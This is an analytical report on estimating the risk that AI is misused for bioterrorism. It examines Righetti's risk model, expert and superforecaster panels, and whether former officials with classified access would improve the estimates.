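# Can former intelligence officials and forecasters stand in for classified access when estimating AI misuse risk?

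## What would a panel be substituting for?

An AI misuse estimate gives the probability that people will deliberately use artificial intelligence to cause serious damage, or the amount of harm expected from such use. AI companies need these estimates to decide whether to release a model and how tightly to restrict it, and regulators need them to decide what to require of the companies. The estimates depend partly on facts that governments keep secret, such as how many people have tried to make a biological weapon and how far they got. Researchers who cannot see those facts have turned to panels of specialists and experienced forecasters, who each give a probability. Such a panel could also include former intelligence officials, who once saw the secret evidence but no longer do.

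### The decision that needs a number

A developer usually begins with capability tests. Its staff ask the model expert-level questions, or they give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, and compare how well the groups do the same task. The improvement that comes from having the AI is called uplift. Neither test measures the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on whether someone wants to cause one, tries, and isn't stopped in time. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks: if a study finds that AI lets an extra tenth of science graduates carry out a difficult piece of virology, how much more likely is an epidemic? He answers with a model that has six parameters, and tests of an AI system can inform only some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review written for governments by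 scientists from many countries, describes this step from capabilities to risk as the main evidence gap for biological and chemical weapons.

In 2025, companies decided to add safeguards without closing the gap in evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI activated stronger safeguards for two of its systems as a precaution because it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model to be over its danger threshold. "Could not rule out" can describe a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-a-million chance. That may be enough to justify a filter that has few drawbacks, but it doesn't much help a company decide on a restriction that would also hinder vaccine researchers.

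Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must already assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists forecasting among the inputs to that analysis.

### Classified access

Classified access means current permission to see secret government information. In the United States, Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires that an agency find the person eligible, that the person sign a nondisclosure agreement, and that the person need to know the particular information. People usually call the first requirement a security clearance. The third restricts access the most. An analyst who works on submarines has no right to read reports about a biological plot, even with a Top Secret clearance, the highest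 level.

Most people also lose access when they leave the job, and they may not take classified material with them. Agencies can waive the need-to-know requirement for former senior policy-makers who were appointed by a president or vice-president. Even then, those people may see only items that they wrote, reviewed, signed or received while in office. Former officials who want newer material have to meet the ordinary conditions again, for example as consultants hired by an agency. They must still keep the classified information they learned on the job secret after they leave.

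Foiled plots are the most obvious secrets that bear on misuse. The public record mostly holds attacks that happened and cases that reached a court, so ten attempts that police stopped early can leave the same record as no attempts at all. The difference matters because a tool that makes attackers more competent is far more worrying if there are ten attempts. Intelligence services also learn what armed groups and states are trying to acquire, sometimes years before anything comes of it. Governments test their own defences too, and keep the results secret because a list of what the authorities would miss is useful to an attacker. Obama's order has categories that fit all of this: intelligence activities and sources, the development of weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities of protective systems. It also lets agencies classify a compilation of unclassified facts when the compilation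 reveals something new, so a tally of plots can be secret even if the individual cases are not.

More recently, the US government has also been collecting test results on AI itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its AI testing unit, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its newest agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). An executive order signed in June directs three agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, according to a letter that month from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd wrote the letter because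 of press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. An outside panel may now lack some of the capability evidence too, at least on cyberattacks.

### Knowledge closed for other reasons

Much of the information a panel lacks is not classified. AI companies keep many test results private and have models that outsiders have never used. A company can share those results under contract with anyone it chooses, whether or not that person has a security clearance.

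Other findings, which biosecurity researchers call information hazards, stay unpublished because they would help someone do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evaluators who withhold some results entirely because they are too sensitive. It also notes that running or publishing a realistic study of AI assistance with weapons could break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often test harmless stand-in tasks instead. Some of the missing evidence therefore doesn't exist even in secret, because nobody has run the studies.

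Information hazards can also limit what panel members tell each other. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise with 169 participants. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, its organisers kept questions about pathogen catastrophes out of the main tournament because they worried about what participants might write in their explanations. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys, giving probabilities without reasons. That was probably prudent, but it meant that participants couldn't change each other's minds on those questions through argument.

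These distinctions affect whom to recruit. A former official may remember how many plots an agency stopped in a given decade, but a career in intelligence doesn't provide knowledge of a company's unreleased model or substitute for an experiment that no one ran.

### Who sits on the panel

A former official here means someone who had classified access through a past government job. The hope is that evidence the other panelists never saw has given this person a sense of how often reported plots turn out to be real, how far amateurs usually get, and how much intelligence agencies tend to miss.

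A domain expert specialises in the subject of the question, here mostly biology or biosecurity, and is supposed to know which tasks are hard and why people fail at them. Organisers use different criteria for expertise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts on AI risks of every kind, accepted people with either two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI lab or a policy think tank, or three substantive research contributions. Someone could qualify without specialist knowledge of pathogens or terrorists. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited more narrowly for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Of their 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study.

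A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, typically about geopolitics. Superforecasters are on the panel for their skill with probabilities. They tend to start from how often similar things have happened, adjust from there, and notice when their own answers contradict each other.

In spring 2025, Righetti paid a panel of six experts ($1,000 each) and five superforecasters ($400 each) to review his model, and advised them to spend about five hours on it. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who founded a research division on unconventional weapons, and Rocco Casagrande, who owned a homeland-security consultancy. People with such careers may well have held clearances. But Righetti chose his experts for the spread of their published views, and Williams and colleagues found theirs through university laboratories, a professional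 consortium, workshops and think tanks. Neither study lists past classified access as a reason for inviting anyone.

### How a panel arrives at a probability

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine people's probability judgments. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. The paper behind that talk, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also distinguishes topics that some people know enough about to make informed predictions from topics that nobody does. AI-enabled mass harm does not clearly belong in either group, because specialists know a lot about its ingredients but no one has had practice at predicting the event.

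Many of these exercises use some form of Delphi survey, which researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, first developed for military forecasting. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the core method, in which a hand-picked, anonymous group answers the same questions several times and sees the other members' answers in between. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to sway the group. Righetti similarly summarised the first answers and the reasons for them, shared the summary, and let people revise. He had also shown everyone his own draft estimates beforehand, and he acknowledges that people may anchor on them.

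A variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between the rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it to estimate uplift. In a companion exercise, reported in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates. They disagreed much more about AI's effect on quantities, such as the number of attackers and how many attempts each one makes, than about its effect on probabilities. This is partly because probabilities cannot exceed one, while counts have no fixed upper limit. But secret evidence would also help most in estimating the number of attackers.

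Small panels are fragile. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), seven experts completed every task, and the organisers had to discard answers from two who had misread the question.

A former official fits awkwardly into any of these procedures. The procedures work partly because members read each other's reasons, and the official may be free to give a higher estimate but not to explain it. The other members then have to decide how much weight to give the official's unexplained estimate.

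Many of the questions require conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event has happened. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, for instance, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This is a baseline risk, the probability before assuming any new capability or safeguard. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That capability may not account for the whole increase, because if AI passes the test early, it is probably also advancing quickly in other ways.

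### Keeping score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better.

Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave 90% to the three that happened and 10% to the other seven scores 0.01. The first forecaster knew the overall rate but could not tell the cases apart. Classified information, if it is worth having, should help forecasters tell them apart.

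Scoring works badly on rare catastrophes. Here is how a single year would score the two forecasts of epidemic risk just mentioned, treating them as the views of two rival forecasters:

| Forecast for the year | Brier score if no epidemic happens | Brier score if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 |
| 1.5% | 0.000225 | 0.970 |

A quiet year favours the lower forecast only very slightly. Its probability is 99.7% under the lower forecast and 98.5% under the higher one, making it about 1.012 times as likely under the lower. If the risk stayed constant, it would take roughly 190 quiet years in a row to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past provides little information.

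Organisers therefore score panels on nearer-term questions and hope that the skill carries over. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of novices with AI help would complete a set of laboratory tasks in a trial. The median forecast was 27%, and the actual share was 5.2%. The same people had also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, including an accidental one, in 2028, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

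That survey raises the two questions that run through this subject. The first is whether a panel without classified access can bring judgment formed on classified evidence into an open estimate. The second is what a two-hundredfold disagreement means. Some members may know something the rest do not, they may interpret the same facts differently, or none of them may have much evidence.

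## Which parts of a misuse estimate depend on secret information?

Righetti's model covers the threat of one person, or a group of up to five, making a known virus and releasing it to start an epidemic. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes states and organised terrorist groups, so it covers only part of the biological risk. It is useful because it splits this part into separate numbers, which makes it possible to ask who would be in a position to know each one.

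### Multiplying out the baseline

Righetti multiplies six parameters. The first three are the number of people who have enough money to try, the share of them who could make a virus in a working laboratory, and the share of those who would also get through the operational steps, such as avoiding arrest. The attempt rate, which he calls the "radicalization rate", is the share of these capable people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to cause an epidemic. The last two parameters are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

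He estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The table shows his central baseline values. The rows for capable people and for releases are products of the rows above them.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
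| Could make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would get through the operational steps | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Attempt rate per year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Expected releases per year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The three groups together produce 0.0081 releases a year, or about one every 120 years. Righetti thinks roughly one release in five would become an epidemic, which makes the baseline risk 0.16% a year. His published figure is slightly different, at 0.15% with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%, because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each parameter from a range.

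Righetti's summary and results tables label the operational row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but his text and arithmetic treat the same numbers as the share who succeed. If 67% of the PhDs and 26% of the others were caught, the model would give about 306,000 capable people, while Righetti reports 89,000. (The rounded values above give 124,000, which is well inside his range.) His number for people without PhDs also varies, from 26% in most tables to 33% in the summary and 50% in the prose, but even 50% would raise the baseline to only 0.2%.

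He uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and reports about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Multiplying his inputs directly gives nearly twice that, because the 2,000 is the median of his simulations, while a few enormous epidemics raise the 2.5 million average.

### What AI changes

In the main AI scenario, a randomised trial has found that an AI system enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make a virus within three months. The system has also helped graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

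Righetti therefore raises the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. He doubles it for the PhDs, to 40%, and raises it to 1% for everyone else. He leaves operational success unchanged because two effects roughly cancel. AI helps with planning, but the people who now get through the laboratory stage are less exceptional than those who managed it without help. He also doubles the attempt rate outside the PhD group, reasoning that more people will try if they expect to succeed.

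These values multiply to 1.1% a year. Righetti's simulations give 1.05%, with a range from 0.15% to almost 13%, and his eleven reviewers' median estimates rose less, from 0.1% to 0.6%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely try.

The scenario's estimate depends heavily on the doubled attempt rate. Without the doubling, it comes to about 0.7%. No laboratory trial can show whether the doubled rate is right, and one reviewer considered raising the rate but decided that would be too speculative.

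The source of the risk also changes, with biology PhDs accounting for about three-quarters of it in the baseline but only about a fifth in the AI scenario.

### What anyone can look up or test

Righetti could estimate the number of people almost entirely from public statistics. He took American figures for degrees and household wealth, then scaled them up to the world. For deaths he used histories of natural epidemics going back to 1600. His range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and a security clearance would do little to narrow it, because nobody has ever caused an epidemic in this way and so there are no secret death counts to consult.

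The experts he interviewed disagreed fiercely about who could succeed in the laboratory. Some thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. Researchers can settle at least part of this without secret information, by giving novices harmless tasks of similar difficulty and counting how many finish. The trial behind Parry and colleagues' forecasting survey was an experiment of this kind.

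But a trial doesn't measure how long an attacker would persist. In the survey that Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of science graduates' chance of success was 0.8% after three months of effort and 7% after a year. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in one month, about a third would last for three and only 8% for a year. He based this on published accounts of terrorist plots and on the survey, and checked it against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He admits these comparisons are weak. Investigators' files on abandoned plots would be much better evidence, and some of those files are presumably secret.

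### Closed, but not classified

Private information has already influenced the model in several places, and most of it seems to have come from outside government. Righetti checked his estimate of how many people have the relevant education and enough money against unpublished work by a biosecurity consultancy. He had calculated from public data that about 100,000 biology PhDs had the means to try, and he settled on 150,000 after consulting private sources.

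Estimates of operational success depend on several kinds of non-public information. Police and intelligence agencies know how they find people and have good reasons to keep their methods secret. Companies know how well their own safeguards work. In the survey, the median expert estimated that about 10% of science graduates could get past one practical obstacle, but a large cluster of experts gave far higher estimates. Some in that cluster cited private red-team studies, in which testers play the attacker to see whether a defence holds. A panel could see those studies under a confidentiality agreement, without security clearance.

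This knowledge could raise the baseline risk from 0.16% to at most 0.34% a year, which is the risk if everyone who could make a virus also got through every operational step. That increase would be serious for whoever runs the safeguards, but it is small compared with the uncertainty elsewhere in the model.

It is harder to tell whether estimating the chance that a release becomes an epidemic depends on secret information. Righetti explains his 20% only in outline because the details are an information hazard. He says it draws heavily on private conversations with experts, and he offers to share more with some decision-makers on request. The survey was little help because the answers fell into two opposed clusters and some respondents had misunderstood the question. Governments may know more from old weapons programmes, but animal experiments cannot reliably predict how a virus would spread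 among people, and access to secret experiments wouldn't remove that problem.

More of this evidence would be secret in his second AI scenario, in which AI also helps to find dangerous new viruses. In the test for that scenario, specialists would work in a secure setting, and judges appointed by the US national security community would assess the result. The yearly risk of an epidemic is only slightly higher than in the first scenario (1.3% versus 1.05%), but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because the epidemics are worse.

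### The attempt rate

People who model cyberattacks can check much more of their work than people who model biological attacks, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Breach reports and records of software flaws give them real data on how many attacks occur, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Successful sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that modellers have to rely on experts' judgments, with no outcomes to test them against. However, governments also hold secret records of some failed and foiled attempts.

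Righetti expects secret information to help most with estimating the attempt rate. He writes that experts disagree about this rate, and that national security agencies may have private data and more options for reducing the uncertainty. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also separates attempts, success and severity, and it likewise places less confidence in its judgments about whether AI will increase attempts than in those about success.

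Without secret data, Righetti tried four routes:

- He counted public cases. One database lists 13 instances between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. Allowing for other evidence, he assumed that about two science graduates in thirty years might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could.
- He looked at other rare violence, such as plots to kill American presidents, mass shootings and pilots who crash their planes deliberately.
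- He estimated how many Americans hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic, and multiplied by how often people act violently on extreme beliefs of other kinds.
- He asked the survey's experts and superforecasters. Some of their answers implied rates as high as one person in a thousand, which he found absurd, so he treated the survey as an upper bound.

The results differ widely, and only partly because the methods differ. In the main text, Righetti puts the rate of presidential plots at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. In the appendix, he puts it at one per 400 million, the rate that 32 plots since the Second World War actually imply. He then averages the evidence from incidents and beliefs there to get one attempt per billion people per year. The model uses 0.03 per million for science graduates, which is thirty times higher. He says that choosing the number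 takes subjective judgment, but the summary table alone doesn't show how much.

### The ricin gap

Righetti uses the poison ricin to show how the public record can mislead. He found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he spoke to felt strongly that the true number of people intending to use ricin was above ten a year, more than thirty times the rate of public incidents.

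Public cases are a patchy guide. *Extremists and the Ricin Threat*, by the ADL, an American organisation that tracks extremism, describes three unrelated cases of poisoned letters in the spring of 2013 alone. None of the suspects seemed to have an extremist ideology, so a search for terrorists might have missed them all. Other cases are hard to classify. *Chemical Terrorism* (National Academies, 2024) describes a foiled plot in which information about the suspect's motive is not readily available, and there is no public sign that the authorities had been investigating him for terrorism. Cases can also reach the public slowly. An Arkansas man who had possessed a biological weapon was indicted a year before the Justice Department (2025) announced his prison sentence.

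The Arkansas investigation involved a county sheriff and a city police department as well as the FBI. This matters for the value of classified access, because federal officials may not have a complete count of cases either. According to a 2022 FBI assessment that Righetti quotes, state and local authorities are not required to report ideologically motivated crimes that they handle themselves, so some of the missing cases may be in local records.

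If the true attempt rate were thirty times higher in every group, a gap the same size as the one for ricin, the baseline epidemic estimate would rise from 0.15% to roughly 4.5 to 5% a year, or about one epidemic every twenty years. This is only an illustration. The ricin gap is an impression that some experts gave in conversation, and it concerns a poison that does not spread from person to person. Someone who posts a poisoned letter to a politician has a particular victim in mind, which is very different from wanting to kill thousands of strangers.

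The next table compares this change with others, using the multiplied-out values. Each figure is the chance of at least one epidemic in a year.

| Assumption | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central values | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Everyone gets through the operational steps | 0.34% | 3.7% |
| Attempt rate 30 times higher in every group | 4.7% | 29% |
| Attempt rate 10 times lower outside the PhD group | 0.12% | 0.33% |

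There are two reasons to doubt that secret attempts could raise the estimate by the full factor of thirty. First, in the model, that increase would mean a capable attacker releasing a virus about once every four years. The chance of a decade without a release would be around 9%, yet no such release is publicly known. A release that infected hardly anyone could have gone unnoticed, though, and fewer people had the skills ten years ago. Second, if agencies have been stopping many more plots than the public knows about, attackers must fail more often than the public record suggests, so lower success rates would offset part of the increase in attempts.

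Righetti's estimate already allows for hidden attempts. He applies the attempt rate only to people who could succeed, but if it held for everyone in each group, his model would imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, most of them hopeless. The public database has 13 cases in about thirty years, and few of those people wanted to cause an epidemic. Adding a multiplier for secret cases would therefore count some hidden attempts twice.

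### When the secret is that little happens

Classified evidence could also lower the estimate. Suppose that intelligence agencies watch closely, have good reason to think they would notice most serious attempts, and have seen two or three in the past decade, where the model implies about 26. An official who knew this could reasonably cut the attempt rate for graduates and everyone else by a factor of ten. The baseline would hardly change, but the AI scenario would drop from 1.1% to 0.33% (last row of the table). A company deciding whether to restrict an AI model would want to know that. But if the agencies had seen so few attempts because they weren't looking, the same evidence would justify no cut, so the official would need to know how good the surveillance was as well as what it found.

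Even a perfect record of past attempts would be less informative about biologists with PhDs. The model implies one attempt from this group about every 22 years. A decade without an attempt would be strong evidence against a rate ten times higher, but it would happen 64% of the time if Righetti's estimate were exactly right, so it could hardly distinguish his estimate from zero. Secret records are therefore least informative about the people who account for most of the baseline, and more informative about the much larger groups that dominate the AI scenario.

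Those records also describe people who were choosing without the help of a capable AI system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports a related difficulty with attacks on targets that nobody would have bothered with before AI, because the baseline number of attackers is zero and can't be scaled up. An agency may know that almost nobody tried to start an epidemic while success looked nearly impossible, but not how many would try if it looked easy. In Righetti's calculations, expected deaths depend heavily on that number. They stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths pass 100,000 a year.

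## What did the 2025 studies ask, and what did they find?

Righetti's calculation depends on one researcher's judgment, so he compared it with the answers of two panels. Williams and colleagues, including Righetti, surveyed 68 people for the Forecasting Research Institute. Soon afterwards, eleven people read a draft of Righetti's report and entered their own estimates into the model. Other researchers have run similar exercises on cyberattacks, where there are many more past incidents to learn from.

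### The survey of 68 people

Williams and colleagues asked participants for the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. Taken literally, "human-caused" covers a state weapons programme or a laboratory accident as well as the lone attackers in Righetti's model.

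The 46 experts included faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshop attendees, and think-tank researchers. Nearly four in five had a doctorate. The shares reported by the Forecasting Research Institute imply that 11 had expertise only in biosecurity, 8 only in laboratory biology, and 27 in both. The remaining 22 participants were superforecasters.

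Besides estimating the baseline risk, participants gave conditional forecasts for thirteen scenarios, each describing a capability a language model might turn out to have. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about experiments. In another, AI gave strong answers to long questions about biological threats. Participants had to assume that the result occurred in the first three months of 2026 and estimate the risk for 2028 again.

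The median expert's estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, or from one such epidemic in about 330 years to one in about 67. Since the event involves at least 100,000 deaths, the increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the superforecasters' results only as "similar" and gives no medians for them.

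Participants also estimated how deadly such epidemics would be. Righetti, who used those answers to check his own figures, notes that participants thought a death toll above 100 million was far less likely than the history of natural epidemics seems to imply. This was more true of the biologists and biosecurity specialists than of the superforecasters. He suggests that a virus capable of killing that many people may be much harder to design on purpose.

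### What two safeguards would do

For the questions about safeguards, participants assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. They then estimated the risk with two measures in place. First, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions through prompting. Second, laws in the major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

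The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make the virus. With both safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. The two safeguards also brought the estimate close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

This is probably the most useful result for a company or regulator, because it concerns something they can decide. It also depends on how well the safeguards would work in practice, which the companies know better than an outside panel.

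The median estimate was lower for the scenario where half of non-experts can actually make a virus (1.25%) than for the one where AI does well on a written test (1.5%), even though the first sounds more dangerous. The difference may be noise, but the first figure should be clearly higher. The institute also reports that several other capabilities led to increases of about the same size. Perhaps many participants took each scenario as a general sign that AI had become dangerous and raised their estimates by a similar amount each time. If so, the survey is better evidence that experts expect AI to add risk than it is of which capability adds the most.

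### Reading the medians

The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each expert median. The interval indicates how far the median might have moved if the organisers had recruited 46 other experts of the same kind. It does not show the range of opinion, which is much wider. The interval typically runs from about the 17th-lowest of the 46 answers to the 30th, so a third of the panel can lie below it and another third above.

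The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't mean that a typical expert multiplied the risk by five, because the organisers took the median separately for each question and the person in the middle can change. Suppose that three experts give baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%. If the first raises their estimate to 1.5% when told that AI has passed the test, the median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though the other two haven't changed their estimates. The real panel was much larger and probably less extreme, but only the individual answers can show how many people changed their minds.

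The article carried by Wish Pittsburgh attributes the figures to the "average" respondent and calls the event a pandemic. Extreme answers affect an average much more than a median. If one of the 46 experts had answered 20%, that answer alone would have added more than 0.4 percentage points to the average, which is more than the baseline itself.

AI had matched the virologists by April 2025, long before most participants expected, but that does not make 1.5% the panel's current estimate. Someone who had expected the result after 2030 might conclude that AI was advancing faster than they had thought and raise their estimate above 1.5%. They might also decide that the test was a poorer guide to real laboratory work than they had assumed and lower it. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to address part of this problem in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and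 June 2026, by having forecasters answer many of the questions under specified scenarios of overall AI progress. The institute says that this only partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress.

### Past government service

The institute describes its experts by field, degree and where it found them. Its summary doesn't list former intelligence officials as a category, but some may have been on the panel, since a think-tank researcher could have worked at an intelligence agency first. Without a record of who had classified access, nobody can compare those people's answers with everyone else's.

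The 0.3% figure measures what specialists in biology and biosecurity believed in early 2025. It would be wrong to call it a substitute for classified access, because the organisers didn't set out to build one and readers can't tell from the published results whether they did so by accident. If former officials on the panel had given answers five times higher than their colleagues', the median would hardly have changed.

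Knowing laboratory biology helps little in estimating the attempt rate, where secret evidence would help most. At least eight of the 46 experts had no biosecurity expertise, so they had no professional reason to know more about the attempt rate than the superforecasters did.

The organisers of a future survey could easily add the missing category by asking whether each participant has ever held a clearance, in what decade, and whether the work concerned biological weapons or terrorism. With only a handful of former officials, they would have to publish the answers in a form that didn't identify anyone.

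### Righetti's eleven reviewers

The second panel was smaller and had much more to read. Righetti's six experts included Gary Ackerman and Rocco Casagrande. The other four were Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant; Forest Crawford, a statistician who works on biological threats at RAND; Jon Laurent, who builds AI systems for scientific research; and Kathleen Vogel, a professor who has written sceptically about how easy biological weapons are to make. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters, choosing people who had given high-quality answers in its survey. Righetti didn't know their views beforehand.

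In March and April 2025, these eleven people read a draft of the report and worked through an online version of the model, spending about five hours each. They gave a low and a high value for every parameter, meant to leave a 5% chance that the true value was below the low one and a 5% chance that it was above the high one. The tool showed them what their choices implied. They could then give a different final answer if they thought the model did not account for something, and several did. Righetti also pointed out clear mistakes to some of them before they revised their answers.

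The medians were close to his own estimates for the baseline, and somewhat lower for the scenario in which AI helps with both laboratory work and planning:

| | Yearly epidemic risk, baseline | Yearly epidemic risk, AI scenario | Expected deaths a year, baseline | Expected deaths a year, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Median of the six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |
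| Median of all eleven reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The experts' expected deaths show again the problem with combining medians from separate questions. In the baseline, dividing 5,000 deaths a year by a risk of 0.2% gives 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, but the same division in the AI scenario gives about 1.2 million. No expert may have believed that AI would halve the death toll, since different people gave the median answers to different questions.

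The median baseline was 0.1% for all eleven reviewers and 0.2% for the six experts, so at least three of the five superforecasters must have put it at about 0.1% or less. As a group, however, the superforecasters set a higher attempt rate than Righetti did. Their range for science graduates went up to one in a million a year, while his stopped at 0.3 in a million. Their overall estimate was still no higher than his, partly because they thought fewer people without science degrees had the means to try.

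Individual answers varied far more than the medians. For some parameters, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's, so each was 90% sure of something the other considered very unlikely. The uncertainty also grew with every step of the calculation. The panel's median low and median high answers differed by a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic, and about a thousand for expected deaths.

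The two surveys, with baselines of 0.3% and 0.1%, overlap too much to be treated as independent studies that agree. Righetti co-wrote the larger survey, used its answers to inform several of his parameters, and took his superforecasters from it. The baselines also refer to different events. His epidemics need only 10,000 deaths, which raises their probability, but they must be caused by a lone attacker or a tiny group, which lowers it.

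### Informing and anchoring

Righetti presents the two panels as complements. People in the large survey answered without seeing his estimates, while his reviewers had seen all of them. He describes the choice of whether to show the estimates as a trade-off between giving people more information and anchoring them to it, since people tend to stay close to the first number they see even when it deserves little weight.

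The reviewers needed information, because few people know offhand how many biology graduates could afford to equip a laboratory or how often lone attackers give up. A draft that explains each parameter helps prevent the misunderstandings that spoiled some answers in the larger survey, and lets reviewers spend their time on the points where they disagree.

But it also makes their agreement less informative. If eleven people read a report that gives a baseline of 0.15% and their median estimate is then 0.1%, they may have confirmed the baseline or may just have stayed near it. Two of the experts had also influenced the draft, since Righetti thanks Ackerman and Casagrande among the people he spoke with during the research.

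In the AI scenario, the median expert reviewer estimated that 350,000 people would be capable of making a known virus, about a third of Righetti's 981,000. This disagreement is more informative than the matching baselines, because anchoring would have pulled the experts toward his number. No one knows how much further apart the estimates would have been if the experts had started without his.

Righetti soon tried the opposite design. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), participants received a 16-page background paper that left out the probabilities and the reasoning behind them. The median participants still agreed with Halstead and Righetti on the rough size of the risk, which suggests that anchoring needn't explain all of the agreement in the biological study. This is weak evidence, because the subject was different and a background paper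 can influence its readers even without probabilities. Halstead and Righetti now think they should have shared everything, because they often couldn't tell why participants disagreed with them.

An organiser could get much of both by asking people for an estimate before and after sharing the draft. The author's numbers couldn't influence the first estimate, and the difference between the two would show how much the draft had changed people's views. Parry and colleagues did something similar with the results of a laboratory trial. People's estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw those results and each other's forecasts.

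### One step of a cyberattack

Cybercrime happens every day, so this kind of survey should be easier to test there. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* is a pilot study from March 2025 about a criminal group that attacks a large company. The attack has six steps, and the organisers asked only for the probability that the group completes one of them, creating and deploying its malware. They told participants to start from 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study for a group without AI.

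The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles ranked by difficulty, measured as the time the fastest human team needed. Those times ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They had fifteen minutes per task, including a short discussion.

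The average estimate was 30 to 35% with the AI models of early 2025 and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve even the hardest puzzles.

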